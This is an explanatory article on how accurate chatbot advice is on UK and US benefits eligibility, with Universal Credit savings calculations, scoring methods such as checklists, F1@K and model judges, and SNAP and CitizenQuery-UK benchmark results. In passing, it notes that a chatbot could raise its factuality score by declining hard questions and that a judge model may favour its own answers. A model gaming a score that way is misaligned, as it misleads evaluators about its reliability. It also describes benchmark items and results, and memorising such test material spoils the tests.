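# Accuracy of language-model advice on benefits, hardship programmes and legal aid eligibility

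## How eligibility rules work and how a chatbot answers a question about them

People who run short of money often do not know what help they could get. Food benefits, monthly income payments, one-off council grants and free lawyers each have their own conditions. Many people now ask a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. For example, someone who has lost a job and has £12,000 in the bank might ask whether it is worth applying for anything. Some people use a general-purpose chatbot, a commercial assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that its maker did not build around one agency's rules. Others use an official chatbot, which a government body offers under its own name. Both run on large language models, systems that generate text from patterns in a very large body of writing. The reply is usually close to a yes or a no, and the person may rely on it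 to decide whether to apply.

### How many people ask

Nobody seems to have counted how many people ask chatbots about benefits, and the nearest figures are about money in general. In April 2026, the consultancy Yonder surveyed 5,026 adults with a bank account for *AI Consumer Research*, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority commissioned, and found that 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task. Among the minority who had sought debt advice in the past year, nearly half had used AI in doing so. Of those who used AI for personal finance, 72% had it summarise or explain information and 61% asked it to suggest what they should do.

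Other UK estimates differ widely. The savings provider OneFamily surveyed 2,000 adults for *One in four Gen Z using AI to make sense of money* and found that 13% had used a chatbot for a financial decision, equivalent to 7.1 million people. Lloyds Banking Group found that 56%, or more than 28 million people, used AI to help manage their money, and that 26% of those users asked about managing debt, according to Credit Connect's *Over 28m use AI to manage their money* (2025). Much of the gap probably comes from wording, since "help manage their money" covers much more than making a decision. The FCA figure is the most reliable of these, though Yonder drew its sample from an online panel and so missed people who are not online. In the FCA's results, only 25% of people with household incomes under £15,000 said they would use an AI tool that reviewed their finances and made recommendations, compared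 with 36% of everyone, but the share was 46% among people the FCA classes as financially vulnerable.

The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026 for JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it. The disputes included evictions, tenancy deposits and debt collection, and one person wanted a script for a phone call with a bailiff about council tax. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone.

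About half of U.S. adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). The 2026 figure comes from a survey of 5,119 adults for Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Because it covers use for any purpose, it is an upper limit on the share who ask chatbots about benefits, but it doesn't show how much lower that share is.

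People also read AI-generated summaries in search results. Three-quarters of UK adults who are online do so at least sometimes, according to figures from the regulator Ofcom cited in the UK Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The Government Digital Service has also run two public pilots of its own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions on subjects from tax to benefits to visas, according to its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Some US states are introducing chatbots to answer eligibility questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*.

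### The parts of an eligibility decision

An eligibility rule is a condition that a person must meet to receive a benefit or service. A claimant normally has to meet several, so failing one can end the claim. Most programmes for people on low incomes have a means test, which is a rule based on income, savings or both. They also have conditions unrelated to money, such as age, residence, immigration status, disability or hours of work. Axios reports that Medicaid will adopt stricter work requirements in 2027 and will recheck the eligibility of people already enrolled more often. Legal aid has a financial test and also requires that the person's problem be one the scheme covers.

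A threshold is the figure at which a rule changes its result. Crossing some thresholds makes a claim fail, while crossing others reduces the payment gradually, which benefits specialists call a taper. Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes, has both kinds. A claimant with children, or with a health condition that limits work, can earn £427 a month if the award includes housing costs, or £710 if it does not, before the payment starts to fall, according to the government's rate tables, *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027*.

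The rules also depend on jurisdiction, meaning the country, state, county or other area whose rules apply to the person asking. SNAP, the main US food benefit, has federal funding, but states or counties run it and some of its rules vary between states. The UK caps the total benefits that most working-age households can receive, and the cap depends on where they live. For a single adult without children, it is £1,413.92 a month in Greater London and £1,229.42 in the rest of Great Britain. UK councils also run their own schemes.

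The correct answer also depends on the date, because the UK government reviews benefit rates each year and raises most of them, a process known as uprating. The work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, told parliament that most increases would take effect on 6 April 2026, according to The Independent. *ADM Memo 05/26* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit in Great Britain, identifies the legal instrument behind the new rates. The standard allowance, the basic monthly amount, rose from £400.14 to £424.90, or about 6.2%, for a single person aged 25 or over. The extra amount for people whose health rules out work or preparation for work was £423.27 a month in 2025/26. It is now £217.26 for most new claimants and £429.80 for existing claimants and some severely ill people. An answer based on last year's figure would therefore give most new claimants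 nearly double the correct amount.

So far this section has described entitlements, which the agency must pay to anyone who meets the conditions. With a discretionary award, a council officer or a charity's panel may turn down someone who meets every published criterion, perhaps because the year's money has run out. Many hardship programmes, the local and often short-lived funds for people in financial difficulty, are discretionary. A chatbot can in principle use the rules and the facts to work out whether someone is due an entitlement, but it can correctly say only that they may apply for a discretionary award.

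### A worked example: savings under Universal Credit

The savings rule in Universal Credit is short enough to work through in full. In *Universal Credit*, its guidance page on money, savings and investments, the UK government gives a lower limit of £6,000 and an upper limit of £16,000. Savings below the lower limit make no difference. Between the limits, DWP assumes that the savings produce an income of £4.35 a month for every £250 above £6,000, counts any incomplete £250 as a whole one, and takes that sum off the payment. Above the upper limit there is usually no entitlement. For savings *S* between the two limits:

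monthly deduction = £4.35 × (*S* − £6,000) ÷ £250, with the result of the division rounded up to a whole number.

The government's rate tables, updated in January 2026, show the same limits and the same £4.35 for 2025/26 and 2026/27. The table below applies them to a single person aged 25 or over with no other income and no extra amounts for rent, children or health. The £6,300 and £14,500 examples come from the government, and the others are calculated from the formula.

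| Savings | Steps of £250 | Monthly deduction | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6,000 | 0 | £0 | £424.90 |
| £6,300 | 2 | £8.70 | £416.20 |
| £12,000 | 24 | £104.40 | £320.50 |
| £14,500 | 34 | £147.90 | £277.00 |
| £16,000 | 40 | £174.00 | £250.90 |
| £16,001 | not applicable | not applicable | no entitlement |

Suppose a chatbot treats £6,000 as the level above which a claim fails, an easy mistake because £6,000 is a real threshold in the same rule. Even if the rest of its reply were correct, it would tell the person with £12,000 that they cannot claim, when they could receive £320.50 a month, or £3,846 over a year.

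Using a correct figure from the wrong benefit is just as harmful. Pension Credit, which tops up the incomes of people over State Pension age, has no upper savings limit. It ignores the first £10,000 of savings and assumes £1 a week of income for every £500 above that. A single pensioner with £17,000 in savings and £200 a week in other income is therefore treated as having £214 a week, £24 less than the £238 that Pension Credit guarantees. Under the Universal Credit savings limit, the same pensioner would get nothing.

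Deciding what counts as savings is harder than the arithmetic. DWP adds a partner's savings to the claimant's, even if the partner cannot claim. It also counts cryptoassets, and money for a child if the account is in the parent's name rather than the child's. Wages count as savings if the claimant has not spent them by the end of the monthly assessment period after the one in which they arrived.

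Debts do not reduce the total. Someone with £18,000 in the bank and a £5,000 credit card debt still counts as having £18,000, which is over the limit. But DWP does not treat paying off a debt as a deliberate attempt to get rid of savings, so if that person clears the card, they have £13,000 left and the savings rule no longer bars a claim. Answering only "no" would be correct on the day but would leave out the most useful information, which is that paying off the card could change the answer.

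### Where the chatbot's reply comes from

A chatbot can base its answer on what the model learned in training, a live web search, or a fixed set of documents. A commercial assistant may search the web for one question and answer the next from training alone, and the user may not notice the difference.

A model's training text stops at a cutoff date. A chatbot answering from training alone generates the words most likely to follow the question, given that text, rather than looking up the savings limit in a table. MoneyHelper, the UK's government-backed money guidance service, says "AI doesn't 'know' things; it predicts them". Typical mistakes are giving an old figure and blending similar rules. A model whose training ended in late 2025 could give the right savings limits, because they have not changed, and then quote the old standard allowance of £400.14. Testing such a model on the savings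 limits alone would make it look more up to date than it is.

With a live search, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the system adds extracts from them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from those extracts. This can fix the problem of old figures if the search finds a current page, but it can also bring in inaccurate pages. The price comparison site MoneySuperMarket says people generally stop qualifying for Universal Credit once their savings reach "£16,000 or more". DWP's staff guidance, *Treatment of capital*, sets the limit at savings up to and including £16,000. Few people have exactly that sum, but a chatbot that copied the commercial page would wrongly tell those who do that they generally don't qualify for a payment that would be £250.90 a month on the assumptions in the table.

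A search can also return a page for the wrong part of the UK. Northern Ireland has its own page, nidirect's *What will affect your Universal Credit payments*. Confusing the two would do no harm here because the limits are the same, but it would with other rules. The disability charity Scope warns its forum users, in *Using AI for benefit advice*, that AI answers on benefits may be out of date or meant for another part of the UK.

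Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches only documents that the developer has chosen. The system fetches the passages that best match the question, and the model answers from them. GOV.UK Chat uses only guidance on GOV.UK. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), an interview study with ten SNAP applicants, used a small system built on the same principle. Jo, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o model Indiana's policy manual and told it to admit uncertainty.

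A fixed collection keeps out stray web pages, but the system can retrieve one relevant passage and miss another. The Government Digital Service reports that when GOV.UK Chat is inaccurate, it has often answered only part of the question. In eligibility questions, the missing part may be the exception that decides the case. For example, people told by the government to move from tax credits to Universal Credit can exceed the £16,000 limit and still qualify for up to 12 monthly assessment periods. A system that retrieved the limit without the exception would wrongly tell them that they do not qualify, and would cite an official source. RAG systems also produce more abstentions (declining to answer or saying that they do not know) because some questions fall outside the documents.

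### False negatives and false positives

A false positive is an answer that a person qualifies when they do not, and a false negative is an answer that they do not qualify when they do. Any of the mistakes above can cause either error. For example, a savings limit that is too low produces false negatives, and one that is too high produces false positives.

A false positive tends to be discovered. Jo and colleagues describe how a SNAP applicant collects payslips and a lease, submits the form, goes through a review and an interview with a caseworker, and receives a decision. An official is likely to catch the error during this process, and the refusal leaves a record. The person has lost time and perhaps some hope. The consequences are worse if the error isn't caught before payment starts. A claimant who leaves out cryptoassets because a chatbot said they do not count may receive too much Universal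 Credit, and DWP will then reduce the monthly payment until it has recovered the money.

After a false negative, the person usually does not apply, so the agency has no form, refusal letter or appeal to count. An agency that checks only the claims it receives cannot tell these people from those who never wanted the benefit. A chatbot's developer can find these cases only by comparing conversations with the eligibility rules.

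Wrong beliefs about eligibility were common even without chatbots. Jo and colleagues cite earlier research in which about half of the people eligible for SNAP mistakenly believed they were not. That share probably refers to eligible people who had not signed up, because the same research found that 27% of that group gave stigma as a barrier. Many people who ask a chatbot may therefore already suspect they are ineligible, and if it wrongly confirms this, they have little reason to check.

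## What counts as an accurate answer

A chatbot's reply about benefits usually includes figures, conditions, next steps and perhaps a phone number as well as a yes or no. Any of these details can be wrong or missing even when the yes or no is right. Measured accuracy therefore depends on which parts of the reply the testers checked and how they combined the results.

### Four faults

People call an answer inaccurate for at least four reasons. The most obvious is that it contains a false statement. SNAP does not pay for hot food, so if a chatbot says it does, someone may try to buy a rotisserie chicken with their benefits and be refused. The example comes from *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, in which Propel, a company that makes an app for SNAP recipients, describes how it tests language models.

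An answer may also leave out a condition. Suppose someone on SNAP has just found a job and asks when to report the new income. The answer "after your first payslip" would be incomplete because the rule varies, and some recipients in California do not have to report the income until their next scheduled report.

A statement can be true but not apply to the person asking. For example, most SNAP applicants in California face no limit on savings, but all applicants in Texas have to meet one. An unemployed Texan with $10,000 in the bank who reads California's rule will probably apply for a benefit that Texas will refuse.

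The remaining fault is a correct answer buried in text that the person did not need. Someone asks whether £12,000 in savings rules out Universal Credit, and the reply covers Pension Credit, council tax and budgeting before saying near the end that they can still claim. Nothing in the reply is false, but a worried reader may stop before reaching that line. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot*, from a UK group that works on tax for people on low incomes, describes a similar problem in a GOV.UK Chat answer about tax. The answer opened with a misleading line and only then told the user to check their income against the threshold.

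An answer can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. For Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, two reviewers scored 2024 models' answers about SNAP and Medicaid out of 5 on separate criteria. Answers to the basic question of who is eligible averaged 4.5 for relevance and 4.2 for being current and specific to the state, but only 2.0 for completeness. A single average of about 3.6 would have hidden the low score for completeness. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a 30-question benefits pilot that also scored factual accuracy, policy adherence, completeness, safety and tone separately.

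### Multiple choice

The simplest test gives the model a question and a fixed set of answers. Propel asks whether an unemployed person with $10,000 can get SNAP, and allows only YES, NO or REFUSE. It asks this for Texas, where the expected answer is NO, and for California, where it is YES. A model that always answers NO would pass the Texas version but fail the California one, so asking about both states tests whether the model takes the state into account.

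One-word and multiple-choice answers test the verdict directly, so false negatives and false positives are easy to count, and marking them requires no judgement. But they reveal little about other faults, such as missing conditions or padding, because they leave no room for them. A model can also guess correctly or pick the right letter for a wrong reason. After a failure, Propel's staff often remove the restriction and read the longer answer to find out what went wrong.

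Propel asks when someone should report income from a new job, and expects the answer "it depends". In another version, it adds that the person lives in California and describes their reporting status, and expects a definite answer. A model that always hedges would pass only the general version. Propel's published set has 25 questions, so each is worth four percentage points of a model's score.

### Expert checklists

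A checklist test lets the model answer in its own words. Specialists list what a good reply to each question should contain, and a grader marks each of these criteria as passed or failed. The criterion pass rate is the share of criteria passed. *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, applies this method to 459 SNAP questions with 2,931 criteria in all.

One of its questions asks how long leftover SNAP money stays on the card of someone in Missouri who no longer qualifies. Under the experts' notes, an answer should include details such as the exact time limit, the notice period and a warning about theft from large balances. The notes also record that Missouri removes money 274 days after issuing it, whether or not the person has used the card. The sample reply gave the 274 days and the notice period but did not confirm which of two federally permitted methods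 Missouri uses. It met three of the five criteria.

A criterion pass rate is the share of checklist items passed, which is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are right. If 100 answers are each graded on a seven-item checklist, a score of 75% means that 525 of the 700 items passed. That score could come from 75 answers that pass every item and 25 that pass none, in which case three-quarters of the answers are perfect. But none is perfect if 75 answers pass five items and 25 pass six, which gives the same score. At least one answer must be perfect only when the score is above six-sevenths, or about 86%.

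With seven items per answer and a 75% pass rate, about 13% of answers would be perfect if passes fell at random (0.75^7 ≈ 0.13). Some questions are harder than others, so passes are unlikely to be random and the true share could be higher, but it can't be calculated from the pass rate alone. In an archived first version of its results, Vals AI wrote that its top model gave "correct answers to SNAP-related questions only 71.7% of the time", but that figure was a criterion pass rate, so the share of wholly correct answers could have been far lower.

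Vals AI also pools the criteria across questions, so a question with ten criteria counts twice as much as one with five. If a model's failures are mainly on long checklists, its share of perfect answers can be higher than its pass rate. A checklist covers only what its writers thought of, so an answer that satisfies every item still scores 100% even if it is padded or includes a false statement that no item rules out.

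### Checking claim by claim

Another method uses a program to split the model's reply into single claims and check each one against a trusted text. For example, "You can still get Universal Credit with £12,000, but your payment will be lower" becomes two claims. Sewon Min and colleagues introduced this approach in *FActScore* (2023), where the score is the share of claims that the trusted text supports. A model can raise this score, called precision, by saying less, so it overrates cautious replies.

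Later work adds recall, which measures how much of the expected information the reply contains. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, combine the two in a score called F1@K to test models on UK government guidance. *K* is the number of facts in the expected answer:

precision = supported claims ÷ claims made

recall = supported claims ÷ *K*, with a maximum of 1

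F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last line is the harmonic mean, an average that is low if either part is low. If the trusted text supports none of the claims, the score is 0.

Suppose someone with £12,000 in savings asks about Universal Credit. The expected answer has four facts: they can still claim, their savings reduce the payment by £104.40 a month, a partner's savings also count, and debts are not subtracted from the savings total. The table scores five invented replies.

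| Reply | Claims made | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four facts and nothing else | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only "you can still claim" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| The four facts and 16 true claims about other benefits | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| The four facts, each stated four times, and four claims about other benefits | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
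| "You cannot claim", with the facts about partners and debts | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The short, complete reply scores 1.00, and a reply with the same facts plus 16 extra claims scores 0.33. This penalises padding, but false claims would lower the score by the same amount, because the method treats any claim that isn't in the expected answer as unsupported. A reply that correctly mentioned a second benefit the person could get would lose marks for it.

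Repetition causes the opposite problem. Majithia and colleagues chose F1@K partly to stop models from raising their scores by repeating themselves, but their printed formula counts every supported claim, including repeats. A reply that made one correct point four times would score 1.00 in this example. They report that the splitting step rarely produced overlapping claims, but they also found repeated information in the wordiest replies. It is therefore hard to tell how much this matters in practice.

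The choice of *K* can also change the score. In *VERISCORE* (2024), Yixiao Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims that the tested models make, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are tested. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues found that changing the group of models shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical replies. Majithia and colleagues avoid this by basing *K* on the expected answer.

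The choice of trusted text matters even more. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote at length. Scores for benefits advice could differ similarly depending on whether answers are checked against a short summary page or the full staff guidance.

Abstentions need to be counted separately. The *FActScore* average covers only the questions a model answers, so a chatbot could improve its score by declining the hard ones. Majithia and colleagues remove abstentions before scoring and report them separately, but they also count as abstentions replies that point out a mistaken assumption in the question without answering it. Such a correction may be the most useful reply for someone who wrongly believes that any savings rule out a claim.

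### Severity

In the table, the reply that wrongly says "you cannot claim" scores 0.57, while the one that says only "you can still claim" scores 0.40. Yet the single claimant with £12,000 in the earlier example would lose £3,846 over a year by believing the wrong reply. That reply scores higher because the scoring method counts every factual claim equally, which Lage and Ostermann list among the basic assumptions of *FActScore* in *OpenFActScore* (2025).

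Checklists usually count minor and serious errors equally. An answer that gets one of seven items wrong scores 86%, whether the error is a helpline's opening hours or a wrong "you do not qualify". The Missouri reply scored only 60%, but its advice to spend each deposit within nine months would have protected the person's money.

Vals AI recognises the problem and wants to classify its questions by their stakes in future versions. That would help, but one reply can contain both a trivial error and a serious one, so the weights would need to apply to individual items or claims. Testers would have to estimate, for each possible error:

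expected loss = chance that the person acts on it × chance that nobody corrects it in time × size of the loss

A false negative would often have a high value for the middle term, because someone wrongly told they are ineligible usually never applies. The size of the loss should include more than the missed payments, since a month without income can lead to rent arrears or a missed appeal deadline. Estimating the two probabilities well would require following people after they read the answer.

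Testers could use rough weights in the meantime. If the verdict counts for 10 points and each of the other six items for 1, the answer with the wrong helpline hours scores 15 out of 16, or 94%, and the one with the wrong verdict scores 6 out of 16, or 38%. The weight of 10 is arbitrary, and a weight of 30 would lower the second score to 17%. Testers would need to ask benefits advisers and claimants to help set the weights, and then publish them. Reporting the false negative rate next to the overall score is simpler and needs no weights.

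### Model judges

Long answers take a long time to mark. In its original study, Vals AI ran 12 models in four set-ups on 230 of its questions. At its average of about 6.4 criteria per question, that comes to roughly 70,000 marks. Most testers therefore use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge receives either the reply with a checklist item or a single claim with the trusted text, and returns a pass or a fail. It can also grade style, as when Propel uses one to check whether a reply to someone facing a $3,000 overpayment demand is simple enough for a sixth-grade reader, roughly age 11 or 12.

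To find out whether a judge is reliable, people who know the subject mark a sample without seeing its decisions, and the testers compare the two sets of marks. Simple agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If experts pass 75% of items, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 75% of the time. Testers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

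Two of the researchers in Amatya and colleagues' study independently marked 300 claims. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, a kappa of 0.50 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Human marks are therefore an imperfect standard. The automatic system agreed with the two researchers' consensus on 84% of the claims, a kappa of 0.65. The claims came from general factual writing, so disagreement about benefits rules could be higher or lower.

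Whether a judge errs by being too strict or too lenient matters as much as how often it errs. On claims where both researchers agreed, the system was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it was too strict and probably made the models look worse than they were. A judge that was too lenient could accept an answer that wrongly tells someone they do not qualify. Vals AI checked four candidate judges against SNAP experts, and the one it chose agreed with them on about four-fifths of criteria.

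Switching judges can also change the results. When Amatya and colleagues had a different model regrade short answers to a set of general questions, up to a third of the marks changed. Majithia and colleagues warn that a judge may favour its own answers when it is also one of the models being tested. The Government Digital Service uses model judges to help compare versions of GOV.UK Chat, but content designers and subject experts also review the answers (*Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

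## How often general-purpose chatbots get benefits questions wrong

According to Vals AI, the best general-purpose model in October 2026 satisfied about 77% of the items on experts' checklists for SNAP questions. In CitizenQuery-UK, a February 2026 test by Majithia and colleagues, 11 models averaged between 0.745 and 0.873 out of 1 on questions about UK government guidance. Neither result measures the share of people who would get a wrong answer. The scores also can't be compared directly, because the marking was probably too strict in the SNAP test and too generous in the UK one.

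### How the SNAP test works

Vals AI began building its SNAP test, Public Benefits Bench, in March 2026. According to its *Vals Public Sector*, Vals AI worked with the non-profit Code for America and the Center for Civic Futures, which funds trials of new technology in public services. The 459 scenarios cover all 50 US states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. Each opens with a question someone might type, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP eligibility in Indiana. Further facts, such as the size of the bonus, come up later in the conversation.

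Vals AI bases its published scores on 230 randomly chosen scenarios. The full set has 2,931 criteria, so the published test probably has about half of them, or roughly 1,470. Because the questions are proprietary, outsiders cannot check the checklists for mistakes.

In each test conversation, GPT-5.5 plays the claimant, and the model under test answers the question and can search the web. Claude Opus 4.7 then marks the conversation against the checklist. Vals AI chose GPT-5.5 to play the claimant because it followed its instructions 99.89% of the time.

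The simulated claimant is more helpful than a real one would be, because it has its facts ready and supplies them when the model asks. In Vals AI's published sample conversation, about leftover benefits in Missouri, the simulated claimant sent five well-organised follow-up questions in one message. Its instructions also contained the expected answer, so its questions could steer the tested model towards a detail it had missed. If the other scenarios work the same way, the scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be with real claimants.

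### SNAP scores in June and October 2026

Vals AI published its first results on 9 June 2026. It has since archived them and replaced them with version 1.1. Both versions have the same number of questions and use the same claimant model and judge, but the same models score differently. These are criterion pass rates for models that could search the web and hold a conversation:

| Model | First version | Version 1.1 |
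|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 71.7% | 70.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 68.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 60.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 60.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.5% | 54.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44.3% | 44.8% |

Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 9.6 points in the first version and by 2.3 points in the second. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence of which gives better advice.

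The archived page carries a notice that performance on the test "has saturated". Testers normally call a test saturated when the top models score too close to full marks for it to distinguish between them. The top score of 71.7% does not obviously fit that description, and on the same page Vals AI warns that no general-purpose model is good enough to trust with SNAP guidance. The notice may just be standard wording for retired tests.

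In its June text, Vals AI also treated the remaining 28% or so as the share of incorrect answers, but a criterion pass rate doesn't measure that.

By 12 October 2026 the leaderboard had 50 models, with Claude Opus 5 first at 76.93% and Laguna XS.2 last at 41.41%. The table lists some of them with their average cost and working time per question.

| Model | Criterion pass rate | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
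| Claude Opus 5 | 76.93% | $3.95 | 30 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.90% | $7.48 | 48 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.64% | $5.95 | 1 h 20 min |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 68.94% | $0.08 | 37 min |
| Kimi K3 | 68.20% | $0.91 | 7 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.51% | $8.85 | 1 h 1 min |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.29% | $1.01 | 3 min |
| GPT-6 Sol | 56.63% | $2.49 | 31 min |

Vals AI argued in June that "general model improvements alone" would not make answers more accurate, because state agencies hold much of the necessary information and do not publish it. Later scores weaken that argument, since Claude Opus 5 scores 8.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on the same version of the test. But a chatbot's benefits advice may not improve when it moves to a newer model. Claude Opus 5.5 scores about six points lower than the earlier Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol scores almost ten points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol.

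### What the time and cost mean for users

Claude Opus 5 took about 30 minutes per question. This includes the model's work and searches over the whole conversation, but not the claimant's replies or the marking. A user would wait in several stretches, but Vals AI considers even the 13 minutes that Claude Opus 4.8 took impractical.

Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 19 web searches per question in the June study. An ordinary chatbot usually replies much faster, so it probably does less checking. Its accuracy may be closer to that of the faster models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, or worse if it doesn't search at all. More searching doesn't guarantee a better answer, though. Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question and passed only 56.6% of the criteria.

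Vals AI also points out that many of the best models require a paid subscription or other expensive access, which people who need SNAP are unlikely to have. Cost looks like less of an obstacle in the October figures. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 67.59% at three cents a question, nearly as high as Claude Opus 4.8, which cost $1.89. But MiMo took 21 minutes, so a charity could afford to run it, but clients might not wait that long for an answer.

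### How strict the judge was

Vals AI's comparison of judges with SNAP experts covered 124 checklist items from 20 conversations, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 80.6% of them. The published breakdown is:

| | Experts passed the item | Experts failed the item |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed the item | 67 | 7 |
| Judge failed the item | 15 | 33 |

The four cells add up to 122 rather than 124, so two items are missing. The 80.6% is the 100 agreements divided by 124, and dividing by 122 gives 82.0%. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the table, is about 0.61.

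The disagreements were lopsided. The judge failed 15 items that the experts passed, and passed only 7 that they failed, so it was stricter than the experts. It matters most for the best models, because they have the most correct material to lose marks on. The judge passed 67 of the 82 items that satisfied the experts, or 81.7%. If it marked every conversation that way, a model whose answers satisfied the experts on every item would score only about 82%. It also passed 7 of the 40 items that the experts failed, or 17.5%. If *p* is the share of items that the experts would pass:

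judge's pass rate = 0.817 × *p* + 0.175 × (1 − *p*)

Claude Opus 5's 76.93% gives a *p* of about 93%. The 12 models in the June study averaged 58.4% in version 1.1, which gives about 64%. These corrections are rough. With so few items, sampling error alone could put Claude Opus 5's *p* anywhere from about 80% to 100%.

The correction could also be wrong because the judge was compared with the experts only on conversations with GPT-5.5 and may grade other models differently. The judge is a Claude model, as are four of the top five models on the October leaderboard. If it favours their style, their corrected scores are too high. Vals AI could check this by regrading the same conversations with another company's model, since all four candidate judges agreed with the experts about equally often (79.0% to 80.6%).

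The share of answers with no faults is even less certain. With an average of 6.4 criteria per question, and assuming failures are random, about 19% of Claude Opus 5's answers would meet every criterion at a pass rate of 77%, and about 63% would at 93%. Vals AI's conclusion that no model is reliable enough may still be right, since even at 93% more than a third of answers would have something missing or wrong. But the pass rate alone does not establish this, and it does not measure how often answers wrongly state that someone does or doesn't qualify, which is the most important error here.

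### Which SNAP questions were hardest

Vals AI classes 34 of the test's 230 questions as "pre-application", the stage at which people ask whether they are eligible. The June models passed 59.7% of the criteria on those questions, close to their overall average. Eligibility also comes up later, for example when someone's hours change or their case is due for renewal. The models passed 56.0% of the criteria on the 70 questions about reporting changes.

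Vals AI also splits the questions into 23 topics. Some of these have very few questions, and the pass rates for those topics are unstable:

| Topic | Questions | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification periods | 2 | 66.7% | 86.1% |
| Overpayment | 4 | 66.3% | 74.2% |
| Benefit cards | 20 | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Work requirements | 33 | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| Household composition | 22 | 53.2% | 55.1% |
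| Income | 43 | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| Citizenship and immigration status | 6 | 52.6% | 51.7% |
| Fraud | 6 | 45.2% | 41.5% |
| Denial | 3 | 38.9% | 41.2% |

Certification periods (the time before a household must renew its claim) were the easiest topic in version 1.1, but the topic has only two questions, and its pass rate rose by 19 points between versions. The hardest topic, denial, has three questions. The pass rate on the 43 questions about income changed by about one point.

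A question's topic and the stage of the claim appear to predict its difficulty about equally well, and neither does so strongly. Pass rates range from 54.8% to 60.3% across the four topics with at least 20 questions, and from 56.0% to 61.1% across the stages with at least 20. Vals AI infers that topic is a far better predictor than stage because pass rates across all topics range from 41.2% to 86.1%, but most of that spread comes from topics with fewer than 20 questions.

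The experts who worked with Vals AI noticed that, regardless of the rankings, models struggled when the answer depended on a local office's own procedures, such as how to reschedule a missed interview. Models also did worse when several rules applied at once, for example who counts as part of the household, which costs are deducted from income and where the state sets its limit. This fits the below-average scores on income and household composition, two of the largest topics. Both are central to eligibility, because a means test nearly always requires the applicant to know whose income counts and how much of it.

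Chatbots did only slightly worse in the ten states where counties or other local bodies run SNAP, with a median pass rate of 57.9% against 59.9% in states that run it centrally. Vals AI suggests the gap is small because several of the ten, including California and New York, are large and so appear often in training data. Those two states also supply a disproportionate share of the questions, while many others have only a handful. The published test has only six questions about citizenship and immigration, too few to show how well chatbots advise immigrants about SNAP.

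### How the UK test works

CitizenQuery-UK covers 16 subjects, from benefits to driving. Majithia and colleagues had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B-Instruct, write questions and answers from 2,781 pages of the government website GOV.UK, and 22,066 pairs remained after cleaning. To make the questions sound natural, they based the style on posts from public forums, mainly Reddit. Each question has an invented asker with an age, an income level and a home nation.

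The researchers tested seven models on 7,355 of the pairs and, because access was limited, four of OpenAI's ChatGPT models on 500. The models had no web search or GOV.UK text, so they answered from their training, but they were given the asker's details, which a real user might not think to provide. The table shows the zero-shot results, for which the models were given no sample answers. "Extra claims" is the average number of claims in a model's answer beyond the number in the expected answer.

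| Model | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Abstentions | Extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.38% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.16% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.71% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.00% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.80% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.20% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.810 | 0.960 | 0.20% | 14.0 |
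| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.797 | 0.933 | 0.22% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.787 | 0.938 | 0.60% | 7.5 |
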